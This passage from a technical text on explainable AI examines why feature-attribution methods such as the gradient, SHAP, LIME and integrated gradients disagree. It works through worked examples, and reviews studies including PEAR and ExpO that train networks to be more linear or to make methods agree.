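Krishna and colleagues derived six metrics from their interviews with data scientists. Most of the interviewees relied on the set of features with the highest scores, typically the top five to ten. Four of the metrics therefore compare the top $k$ features of two attributions, ranked by absolute score. Each one counts certain features and divides the count by $k$:

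- **Feature agreement** counts the features that appear in both top-$k$ lists.
- **Rank agreement** counts the features that have the same position in both lists.
- **Sign agreement** counts the features that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** counts the features that have the same position and the same sign.

The other two metrics apply to any set of features the user selects. **Rank correlation** is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order.

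Consider two invented attributions for the electricity classifier, limited to four features:

| Feature | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Transfer | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Price | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Time of day | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The top-$k$ metrics depend heavily on $k$:

| Metric | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
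| Sign agreement | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

By feature agreement, the two attributions have nothing in common at $k=1$ and match perfectly at $k=2$. Rank agreement is still 0 at $k=2$, because demand and the transfer have swapped places. Over all four features, only one of the six pairs is in a different order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.83. Two features differ by one rank each, which gives a rank correlation of

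$$1 - \frac{6\,(1^2+1^2)}{4\,(4^2-1)} = 0.8$$

Neither of these high values reflects that the transfer counts against UP in A and in favour of UP in B. If we rank the features by signed score instead, the transfer is last in A and first in B, and the rank correlation drops to −0.2. Krishna and colleagues do not specify which ranking to use in their definition of rank correlation, so anyone who reports this metric should state which one they used.

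Unrelated attributions also get different values on different metrics. Two random rankings of $d$ features have an average feature agreement of $k/d$, a rank agreement of $1/d$, a pairwise rank agreement of 0.5 and a rank correlation of 0. With seven features and $k=5$, any two top-five lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings average 0.71. Rank agreement can be misleadingly low. If two rankings are identical except that the last feature in one is first in the other, every other feature shifts by one place and rank agreement is zero.

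### How much popular methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues computed these metrics for six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. They used two tabular datasets, COMPAS and German Credit. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, labelled high or low risk by a commercial algorithm. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree model, though they could not apply the gradient methods to the trees. They also explained the predictions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and a recurrent network that sorts news stories by topic. For methods that sample, they used enough samples that more would barely have changed the attributions, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

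On the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The same pattern appeared in the logistic regression, whose logit is exactly linear.

Curvature in the probability cannot explain this pattern either. The gradient of a logistic regression's probability $p$ is $p(1-p)\,w$, which is proportional to the coefficients $w$ at every input. So whether the methods explain the logit or the probability, the gradient and SmoothGrad rank features by $|w_i|$, and the other two methods, with a zero baseline, rank them by $|w_ix_i|$. Kernel SHAP also returns products, whereas LIME for tables returns coefficients if it does not use bins. Without bins, 9 of the 15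 pairs of methods compare coefficients with products, so an average over all 15 would show disagreement even for a perfectly linear network.

On both datasets, the methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on the logistic regression. This fits the agreement claim, but Krishna and colleagues did not measure how linear the networks were. They also found lower rank agreement on German Credit than on COMPAS, and suggested its larger number of features as a reason. Some of the difference is expected by chance, because random rankings have an average rank agreement of 0.05 with German Credit's 20 features and 0.14 with COMPAS's seven.

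For the news stories, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. For the images, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units matters. However, integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the pixel values and SmoothGrad does not, so these two methods could disagree even on a linear model. Other pairs of gradient-based methods had similarly low correlations.

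They then showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, choosing for each pair of methods the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, 68% of the answers were that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7%, often because of a method's theory or publication date. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two measured how faithful the explanations were to the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues responded by making agreement a goal of training.

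### Correlated features

SHAP can give conflicting explanations of a linear model even when the reference data are the same. Its scores depend on $v(S)$, the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Marginal sampling fills in the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones, while conditional sampling uses only cases that match the known ones. The two methods are equivalent if the features are independent.

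Suppose the model is $f = X_1$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when only $X_1$ is known. When only $X_2$ is known, marginal sampling gives $\mathbb{E}[X_1] = 0$, but conditional sampling gives $\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = 1] = 0.8$.

With marginal sampling, $X_1$ adds 1 in either order and $X_2$ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). With conditional sampling, they are

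$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0.4$$

Conditional sampling therefore gives 40% of the credit to a feature the model does not use. At the input (0.5, 1), the conditional scores are (0.1, 0.4), so the unused feature ranks first.

Conditional sampling can also separate methods that would otherwise coincide on a linear model. In the example, knowing $X_1$ alone raises the expected output by 1 and knowing $X_2$ alone raises it by 0.8, but knowing both raises it by only 1. The features interact in $v$, although they do not interact in $f$. The scores at (1, 1) then depend on how a method handles this interaction:

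| How the method scores a feature | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Added first, with nothing else known | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Added last, with the other feature known | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |

Marginal sampling describes the function that the model computes, while conditional sampling describes what each feature reveals about the output in this population. Marginal sampling is often criticized for evaluating improbable inputs, such as $X_1 = 2$ with $X_2 = -2$, where a network may behave erratically. This is harmless for a linear model, because the same formula applies everywhere, but linearity does not make the two versions agree. For tree models, Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal sampling by default and discussing conditional results when the correlation is structural and meaningful.

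### Finding regions where explanations agree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement between methods that mask features to two sources: interactions and dependence between features. They remove it by splitting the data into regions. One of their examples is

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, $X_1$ is standard normal, and $X_4$ is normal with mean $X_3$ and variance 1. On its own, $X_1$ has an average effect of zero, because positive and negative values of $X_2$ cancel out, but with $X_2$ known its effect is $3x_1x_2$. Splitting the data by $X_2$ resolves this conflict, because the effect is $3x_1$ in one half and $-3x_1$ in the other.

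$X_4$ enters the model linearly, yet methods give it different scores too. At $X_4 = 1$, marginal sampling gives it a score of 2 when it is added first. Conditional sampling adds the expected value of $X_3$ given $X_4 = 1$, which is 0.76, for a total of 2.76. If we split the data by $X_3$, knowing $X_4$ adds no information about $X_3$, and the two scores are equal.

However, their common value is 0, rather than 2 or 2.76, because the method also restricts the reference data to the region. Among cases with $X_3 = 1$, the average of $X_4$ is 1, so a case with $X_4 = 1$ gets a score of 0. Some of the agreement therefore comes from comparing each case with more similar ones, much as moving the baseline of the two-neuron network into its linear region made the baseline methods agree.

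GRANITE finds regions in real data by growing a small decision tree, using the splits that reduce disagreement most. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals. For a neural network, one round of splits reduced the disagreement between scores that included all of a feature's interactions and scores that included none to 26% of its original level. Two rounds reduced it to 10%, and three to 3%. The disagreement between marginal and conditional scores fell to 37%, 15% and 11% of its original level after one, two and three rounds.

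The model does not have to be linear within each region. In the GRANITE experiment with a tree model, the hour of the day had a strongly curved effect, with rush-hour peaks on working days and an afternoon peak on other days. Once the tree had separated the two kinds of day, the scores largely agreed about these curves. GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as they do here. If they change smoothly, it may need too many regions to interpret.

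### Baselines and replacement values

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most disagreement comes from different baselines. They trained a ReLU network on data in which one feature, $X_2$, has a mean of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. Their four groups of methods measure different things, which a case with $X_2 = 2$ makes clear. If the network has learned this effect perfectly, the scores are:

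| What the group measures | Methods | Score for $X_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a small change | Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 |
| Contribution relative to a fixed reference, usually zero | Gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation | 2 |
| Contribution relative to a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 2 for a zero baseline, 0 for the mean |
| Contribution relative to many data points | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | 0 |

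DeepSHAP and expected gradients average the results of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients over many baselines from the data.

To show that the contribution methods nevertheless track the same effects, Koenen and Wright correlated each feature's scores with its true contributions across 1,000 test cases. With standardised features, most of these methods had high correlations, although gradient × input did worse on non-linear effects. On COMPAS, different contribution methods' scores for the same feature also correlated strongly with one another, even where the methods ranked features differently within a single explanation.

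Both can be true in a linear model. For each feature, the scores $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ under two baselines differ by a constant, so they correlate perfectly across cases. Within a single case, these constants differ between features and can reverse the ranking. The correlation test therefore shows that baselines cause much of the disagreement, but someone who has to explain one loan decision may still face conflicting rankings.

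The gradient had correlations near zero. This is expected for linear effects, because the gradient gives a feature the same score in every case, whatever the feature contributes. In another test, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and Koenen and Wright checked whether each method ranked these ten highest. The gradient did so almost perfectly for linear effects. Integrated gradients with the mean as the baseline did worse, probably because an important feature gets a score near zero whenever its value is close to average. The simulations had no correlated features or interactions, the two sources of disagreement that GRANITE targets, so they cannot show that baselines matter more than those two sources.

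Methods that remove parts of an image require the same choice, since something has to replace the missing pixels. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested this on a network that maps floods in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch at a time and measured how the predicted probabilities changed elsewhere in the image. When they used the image's minimum value as the replacement, water and land both had mostly positive scores. When they used the average value of land, water had negative scores in several groups of images, as if it counted against the network's prediction of water. Shuffling the pixels within each patch gave the highest scores to the shoreline.

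The minimum is a poor replacement value for missing information, because water looks dark on radar and a dark patch on land resembles a flood. Schlegel and Hänsch checked the explanations by deleting the highest-scoring regions first. When the explanations were computed with the minimum, the network's map stayed accurate until late in the deletion, so the top regions were not the ones it relied on most. When they were computed with the average of land, accuracy dropped sharply early on in the images where water ranked first, but not in those where land did. Deleting a region also meant filling it with other values, and when Schlegel and Hänsch first used random noise for this, the network labelled all the deleted regions as water.

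A linear model would have some of these problems too. If a pixel has a coefficient of 2 and a value of 0.3, replacing it with 0.1 gives a score of 0.4 and replacing it with 0.5 gives −0.4, so a change of sign between replacement values would not be evidence of nonlinearity. On a linear model with fixed replacement values, however, the score of a large patch is exactly the sum of the scores of the small patches that make it up, so a mismatch between the two would be evidence of nonlinearity.

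Sarpong and Commey propose checking for such differences before treating a disagreement as real. The analyst would first confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as pixels or patches, then compare their baselines and whether they sample marginally or conditionally. The last step is to estimate how much each method's result would change with more computation. Only a disagreement that remains after all these checks counts as substantive. Most of the comparisons by Krishna and colleagues would fail at least one of them. For instance, the gradient and Kernel SHAP measure different quantities, so their disagreement would reveal little about the COMPAS network.

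### A linear model whose weights follow the noise

Matching the settings does not help if people disagree about what an explanation should describe. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, show this with a linear model that recovers a signal $y$ from two measurements:

$$x_1 = y + \varepsilon, \qquad x_2 = \varepsilon$$

The second measurement, $x_2$, is just the noise $\varepsilon$, which also affects $x_1$. The best linear model is $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise and recovers $y$ exactly. Its coefficients are 1 and −1, so the gradient gives the two features equal importance, although $x_2$ contains no information about $y$. If the second measurement were $2\varepsilon$, the best coefficients would change to 1 and −0.5, even though the signal is the same.

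Kindermans and colleagues define the ideal attribution as the coefficients multiplied by only the part of the input that comes from the signal. For $y = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the input is (2.5, 2), and the possible explanations are:

| Explanation | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 2.5 | −2 |
| Coefficient × signal | 0.5 | 0 |

They conclude that several popular methods fail to give the theoretically correct explanation of a linear model. That is too strong in general, because people can reasonably ask different questions about the same linear function. If someone sets $x_2$ to zero, the output jumps from 0.5 to 2.5, so an engineer debugging the model needs to know that it depends on $x_2$. But the coefficient of $x_2$ would mislead a neuroscientist who wants to know which sensor picks up a brain signal.

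We cannot answer the neuroscientist's question from the function alone, because many combinations of signal and noise lead to the same coefficients. Kindermans and colleagues therefore propose PatternAttribution, which estimates the direction of the signal from how inputs and outputs vary together in the data. In VGG16, a large image classifier, these learned directions captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the neuron's weights did, so noise cancellation seems to matter in deep networks too.

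### Different explanations from equally good models

Thackshanaramana B used a single explanation method, SHAP, to compare different models. The study trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then computed SHAP values for the test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

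In a dataset of people's incomes, the top three features differed between XGBoost (a tree model) and the logistic regression in 199 of 200 cases. XGBoost's explanations emphasised marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's emphasised education, sex and age. The relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife", so a model can use a person's sex without using the sex column. An auditor who looks for sex among the top features might flag only the logistic regression.

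Thackshanaramana B attributes the gap to the type of model, but some of it may come from the explanation methods. The study used TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for tree models, to explain the trees, and Kernel SHAP to explain the logistic regression. Sarpong and Commey point out that TreeSHAP has a marginal version and a version closer to conditional sampling, while Kernel SHAP is marginal by default. When the study used LIME to explain both types of model, on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

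In a controlled test on identical data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1, compared with 0.37 for XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings use no random sampling, so changing the seed would normally produce the same model.

A further experiment included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
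|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.51 | 48.8% |

The study's linear models agreed best because their solutions tend to be similar, not because each model is easy to explain. They were logistic and ridge regressions, whose training problems each have a single best solution. Training a neural network has no such unique solution, so even two networks that are exactly linear around an input can have different coefficients there.

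## The direct test: training for agreement and training for linearity

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by changing the network instead of the explanation methods. Their training method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), penalises a network when two attribution methods disagree. The resulting networks were also closer to linear, so they tested whether making networks more linear in another way, by increasing weight decay, would raise agreement too. By their measure, networks trained with more weight decay were also closer to linear, but agreement between the methods barely improved.

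### The PEAR loss

PEAR adds a second term to the usual classification loss. For each training example, it computes two attributions, $a$ and $b$, and lowers the loss when they are correlated:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(a,b) + (1-\mu)\,p(a,b)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss, $p$ is the Pearson correlation of the scores, and $s$ is the Spearman correlation, which uses the features' ranks by absolute score. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much agreement counts compared with accuracy. Most experiments used $\mu = 0.75$, which puts three quarters of the weight on the rank correlation. This value came from a coarse search.

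The equation above corrects the sign in front of the correlations, which is a plus in the published version. Training minimises the loss, so a plus sign would push the two attributions apart, the opposite of what happened in the experiments. The published correlation formulas also divide by the lengths of the vectors without first subtracting their means, so identical attributions could score below 1. This is presumably a misprint too.

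Spearman and Pearson correlation can each miss a disagreement that the other detects. Attributions A and B for the electricity classifier give the transfer opposite signs, but their Spearman correlation is 0.8 because the ranks are based on absolute scores. Their Pearson correlation is −0.38. The attributions (5, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and (5, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) have a Pearson correlation above 0.999 because they share one dominant feature, but their Spearman correlation is only 0.2.

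Backpropagation requires a derivative of every part of the loss. Ranks change in jumps, so PEAR replaces them with "soft" ranks that vary smoothly with the scores. The attribution methods must also be differentiable, and Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the gradient and integrated gradients.

### Why this pair should make a network more linear

Integrated gradients use the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. If this average has to match the gradient at the input, the easiest solution may be a gradient that is constant along the line, as in a linear model.

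The argument holds only if integrated gradients is computed without its usual last step, multiplying the average gradient by the change in each feature. With that step, the two methods would rank features differently even on an exactly linear network. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe integrated gradients as an average gradient, and some of their results, discussed below, suggest that they left out the multiplication.

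A network can also achieve a low loss without being linear. Correlations ignore the size of an attribution, so only the direction of the gradient matters. For example, the function $e^{w\cdot x}$ is nonlinear, but its gradient, $e^{w\cdot x}\,w$, points in the same direction everywhere and is therefore perfectly correlated with the average gradient. A network can also get a high Pearson correlation by relying overwhelmingly on one feature, as in the example with a score of 5.

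### How much agreement rose, and at what cost

The experiments used three datasets from OpenML, each with two classes of roughly equal size:

| Dataset | Features | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 6 | 7,933 | 2,645 |
| California Housing | 7 | 15,475 | 5,159 |
| Electricity | 7 | 28,855 | 9,619 |

Every network had three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared six attribution methods on the test data: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP.

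On California Housing, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Seven features form 21 pairs, so the two methods ordered about 20 pairs the same way, up from about 18. The agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%, although PEAR training used neither method. Agreement also improved on the other datasets and on all six metrics that Krishna and colleagues proposed.

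The accuracy cost varied between datasets. The networks in this table used $\mu = 0.75$ where PEAR was on, and the weight decay was 0.0002 except in the last column:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | PEAR, $\lambda=0.5$ | PEAR, $\lambda=0.75$ | Weight decay 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% |
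| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 76.9% |

The drop of 1.7 percentage points on California Housing is about half of the ordinary network's advantage over logistic regression. For a user willing to give up that much accuracy for clearer explanations, logistic regression is a serious alternative. On Electricity, PEAR lost only about 15% of the network's advantage.

Schwarzschild and colleagues say that accuracy stays well above that of linear models even when $\lambda$ is high. This holds for most of their settings, but with the Pearson term alone and $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy on California Housing was 80.3%, below that of logistic regression.

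They also report that explanation methods agree strongly on XGBoost, a tree model, for many tabular datasets. A tree model's output is constant between its splits and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and its tangent is useless as an explanation. Evidently, methods that only query a model's outputs, such as LIME and SHAP, can agree strongly even if the model is not locally linear.

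### Do the explanations still identify the right features?

Methods could also agree because the attributions had become uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones, retrained the networks, and counted how often a random feature appeared among the top five. Rankings chosen at random would include one over 98% of the time. The table gives the percentage for ordinary networks, followed by the percentage for PEAR with $\lambda = 0.5$:

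| Method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| Gradient × input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |

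They conclude that PEAR does not corrupt the explanations. On Bank Marketing and Electricity, no percentage rose and most fell. On California Housing, however, the percentage rose for five of the six methods and more than doubled for SHAP. At $\lambda = 0.5$, PEAR also reduced accuracy the most on this dataset.

The implementation of integrated gradients probably did not multiply by the feature values. Its percentages are close to those for the gradient and far from those for gradient × input, and we would expect the reverse if it had.

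The SmoothGrad result on Bank Marketing is some of the best evidence that PEAR makes networks more linear around their inputs. In the ordinary networks, the gradient at the input almost never ranked a random feature in the top five, but SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did so in 43.1% of cases. Unless SmoothGrad used too few samples, the gradient must have varied a lot between copies. With PEAR, the figure was 0.1% for both methods, as expected if the gradient kept roughly the same direction across the copies. This comparison uses only rankings, so the scale of the logits cannot affect it.

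The test shows whether explanations ignore features that carry no information, but a method could pass it and still rank the informative features in the wrong order.

### The comparison with weight decay

Schwarzschild and colleagues fit linear functions to the logit on ten random planes through the test data and used the error of these fits to measure linearity. On Electricity, this error fell as $\lambda$ rose. The logit's contours on such planes also became straighter, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ they resembled those of a linear model. Straight contours alone do not show that the logit is linear, because $e^{w\cdot x}$ has them too. Only a linear function has contours that are both straight and evenly spaced.

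They then trained networks without the agreement term, using weight decay values of 0.0002, 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2. The linear-fit error fell by a similar amount, but agreement between the attribution methods showed "near-zero improvement". They rejected the hypothesis that linearity implies more explainer consistency and concluded that linearity alone does not seem to be enough.

This is a valid counterexample to the broad claim that lowering the error on these planes always raises agreement. It is less clear whether it also counts against the agreement claim, which concerns linearity in the neighbourhoods that the methods use. The objections below follow from the experiment's design, and nobody seems to have tested them.

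**The logits may simply have shrunk**, which alone would lower the error on the planes. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers, four weight matrices and no constant terms, making every weight 10% smaller multiplies the logits by $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The linear-fit error and every attribution score for the logit then shrink by 34%, so the scores keep their ranks and signs. Shrinkage alone would therefore produce the experiment's result, a lower error with no change in agreement.

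Shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation at the strongest weight decay, 0.2. Scaling the logits does not change the predicted classes, but accuracy on Electricity fell from 81.3% to 76.9%, so the function's shape must also have changed. At a weight decay of 0.02, accuracy was 81.6%, and whether shrinkage is the whole explanation remains open for networks in that range.

The planes connect distant test inputs, and most of the points where the attribution methods evaluate the logit don't lie on any of them. Weight decay could therefore make the logit more linear on the planes but leave it just as curved at those points.

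The comparison of linearity covers one dataset. The same weight decay coefficient can also have very different effects on different datasets. At every step, the optimiser, AdamW, multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.2 and the initial learning rate of 0.0005, the factor is 0.9999. If the learning rate stayed constant, this alone would shrink a weight by about 74% over 30 passes through the Electricity data in batches of 64. The shrinkage would be only 31% on Bank Marketing, which has fewer examples and therefore fewer steps. This may be why the strongest weight decay hurt accuracy on Electricity but barely changed it on the other two datasets.

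Some pairs of methods cannot agree fully even on a linear network, because one method returns coefficients and the other returns products. An average over all pairs therefore understates any improvement that linearity brings to the others. The agreement scores of the logistic regression would show the highest value that linearity alone could achieve on each dataset.

PEAR and weight decay may also change the coefficients in different ways. For example, suppose a linear model has coefficients (3, 2) and the input is (0.5, 1). Multiplying each coefficient by its input gives (1.5, 2), so gradient and gradient × input rank the features in opposite orders. With coefficients (5, 1), the products are (2.5, 1), and both methods rank the first feature higher. Both models are exactly linear, but the second has more widely spaced coefficients.

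PEAR directly favours such spacing, because small changes in the gradient don't alter a ranking with large gaps. Weight decay may shrink the gaps. If the prices in New South Wales and Victoria were always equal, a linear model would make the same predictions with coefficients (2, 0) or (1, 1). Weight decay favours (1, 1), because its squared coefficients sum to 2 rather than 4. The two features are then tied, and the slightest difference between methods determines which ranks first. The resulting loss of agreement could cancel a gain from greater linearity.

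### Training directly for a good linear fit

Weight decay affects linearity only indirectly. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalised nonlinearity itself. At each training step, their method, ExpO, draws random points around an input, computes the network's outputs there, and fits a linear function $\beta$ to them by least squares. It then adds the remaining error to the training loss, multiplied by a constant:

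$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \big(f(x'_j) - \beta\cdot x'_j\big)^2$$

This training target is the error of the best linear fit, described in the section on measuring linearity. Plumb and colleagues standardised all the features and drew the points from normal noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. To test the networks, they explained new inputs with LIME and measured how well its linear surrogate predicted the network's outputs in a smaller neighbourhood, with $\sigma = 0.1$.

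They used seven regression datasets. One was almost perfectly linear to begin with, and these are the results for the other six:

| Dataset | Prediction error, ordinary → ExpO | Error of LIME's surrogate, ordinary → ExpO |
|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 |
| Housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 |
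| Red wine quality | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 |
| Song release years | 0.58 → 0.56 | 0.117 → 0.029 |

Both columns are mean squared errors, and the outcomes have a variance of 1. For house prices, the surrogate's error therefore fell from 14% of the outcome's variance to about 6%, with almost no loss of accuracy. LIME's explanations also differed less between nearby inputs.

These improvements, unlike those in plane error, can hardly come from smaller outputs. A classifier can shrink its logits without changing any predicted class, but a regression network that shrank its outputs would predict badly, and the prediction errors did not get noticeably worse.

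Plumb and colleagues also tried ordinary L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights much as weight decay does. It had no noticeable effect on how well linear explanations fitted their regression networks. This casts doubt on the weight-decay experiment's premise that penalising large weights makes a network more linear around its inputs. The lower plane error in that experiment's classifiers may have come largely from scale instead. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different data and measures.

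ExpO shows that developers can make networks much more linear in a chosen neighbourhood, often without losing accuracy. Plumb and colleagues explained their networks with both LIME and MAPLE, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data, but they did not compare the two methods' scores, so their results do not show that making networks more linear makes attribution methods agree.

One of their examples also shows how retraining changes the network that the methods explain. For one house, LIME's explanation of the ordinary network had 11 non-zero coefficients after rounding, the largest being −0.4 for the distance to employment centres. Its explanation of the ExpO network had seven, the largest being −0.5 for the share of lower-status residents, with no other above 0.2 in size. This explanation approximated its network better, but its coefficients were also fewer and more widely spaced. Either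 change could explain any improvement in agreement between the methods.

ExpO has a version that needs less computation because it varies only one randomly chosen feature at a time. This version reduced the surrogate's error on the housing data to 0.064, nearly as much as the full version did. However, it cannot detect interactions between features. The function $x_1x_2$ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so it incurs no penalty.

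This matters because some methods, such as occlusion and Shapley values with the same baseline, disagree only about interactions. Herbinger and colleagues prove this for any two methods that remove features in the same way and differ only in how they credit interactions. The one-feature version of ExpO might therefore make a network more linear without making such methods agree more.

Unlike PEAR, ExpO tested its explanations on people. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk used the explanations to raise the predicted price of a house to a target range by changing one feature at a time. They needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of the 54 participants in the analysis, 28 found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference. The task suits ExpO well because it depends on predicting the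 effect of small changes, and a good linear fit provides those predictions.

Schwarzschild and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether PEAR would help people make better judgments. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) raises the same concern and recommends measuring how similar explanations are instead of training for agreement.

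### Agreement in text models

Agreement can also rise when the loss has no agreement term. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) studied a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on four tasks, including classifying film reviews. They compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and a Shapley variant of each.

Both networks turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word alone, and then into a hidden state that also reflects the surrounding words. Jukić and colleagues suspected that methods disagree because the hidden states of different words become too similar. One of their remedies, called tying, penalises the squared distance between each word's hidden state and its embedding.

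Tying raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.52–0.72 to 0.80–0.93 in the recurrent network, depending on the task, and from 0.28–0.36 to 0.51–0.60 in DistilBERT. The F1 score, a measure of classification performance, fell by at most 0.03. A second remedy, which pushes the hidden states of a text apart, was less reliable. It raised the recurrent network's correlation from 0.52 to 0.98 on one task but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64 on the long film reviews.

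They did not measure linearity. Tying does limit how much the surrounding words can alter a word's hidden state, so it may work by weakening interactions between words. That would fit the theorem of Herbinger and colleagues, but it would provide little evidence about curvature in general.

Another finding by Jukić and colleagues seems to contradict the agreement claim. Explanation methods agreed less on easy texts, which the network always classified correctly during training, than on texts where its predictions varied. On one task, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.48, respectively. They report that the network is smoother around the easy texts and suggest that this smoothness makes explanations less reliable.

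However, their measure of smoothness is the size of the gradient, not how fast it changes, so a linear function with large coefficients would count as sharp. Where the gradient is small, even a slight change in it can reorder the features, so normalised curvature could be high around the easy texts even though the network is nearly flat there. Flatness also doesn't fully explain the gap in agreement, which remained with tying even though the gradient's size no longer depended on how easy a text was.

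In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) instead trained for a match between a model's answer and its written explanation. They asked two Llama models to answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers. The same attribution method scored the words of the question twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation. The researchers then tuned the models to favour explanations whose scores ranked the words in a similar order to the answer's scores.

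The method and the input stay the same here and only the explained output changes, so this is neither agreement nor stability. The gains carried over to new subject areas but not to other attribution methods, whereas PEAR's gains spread to methods that its loss did not include. The reason may be that PEAR changes the shape of the function that all the methods describe, while this tuning mainly changes which explanations the model writes.

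### An experiment that would isolate linearity

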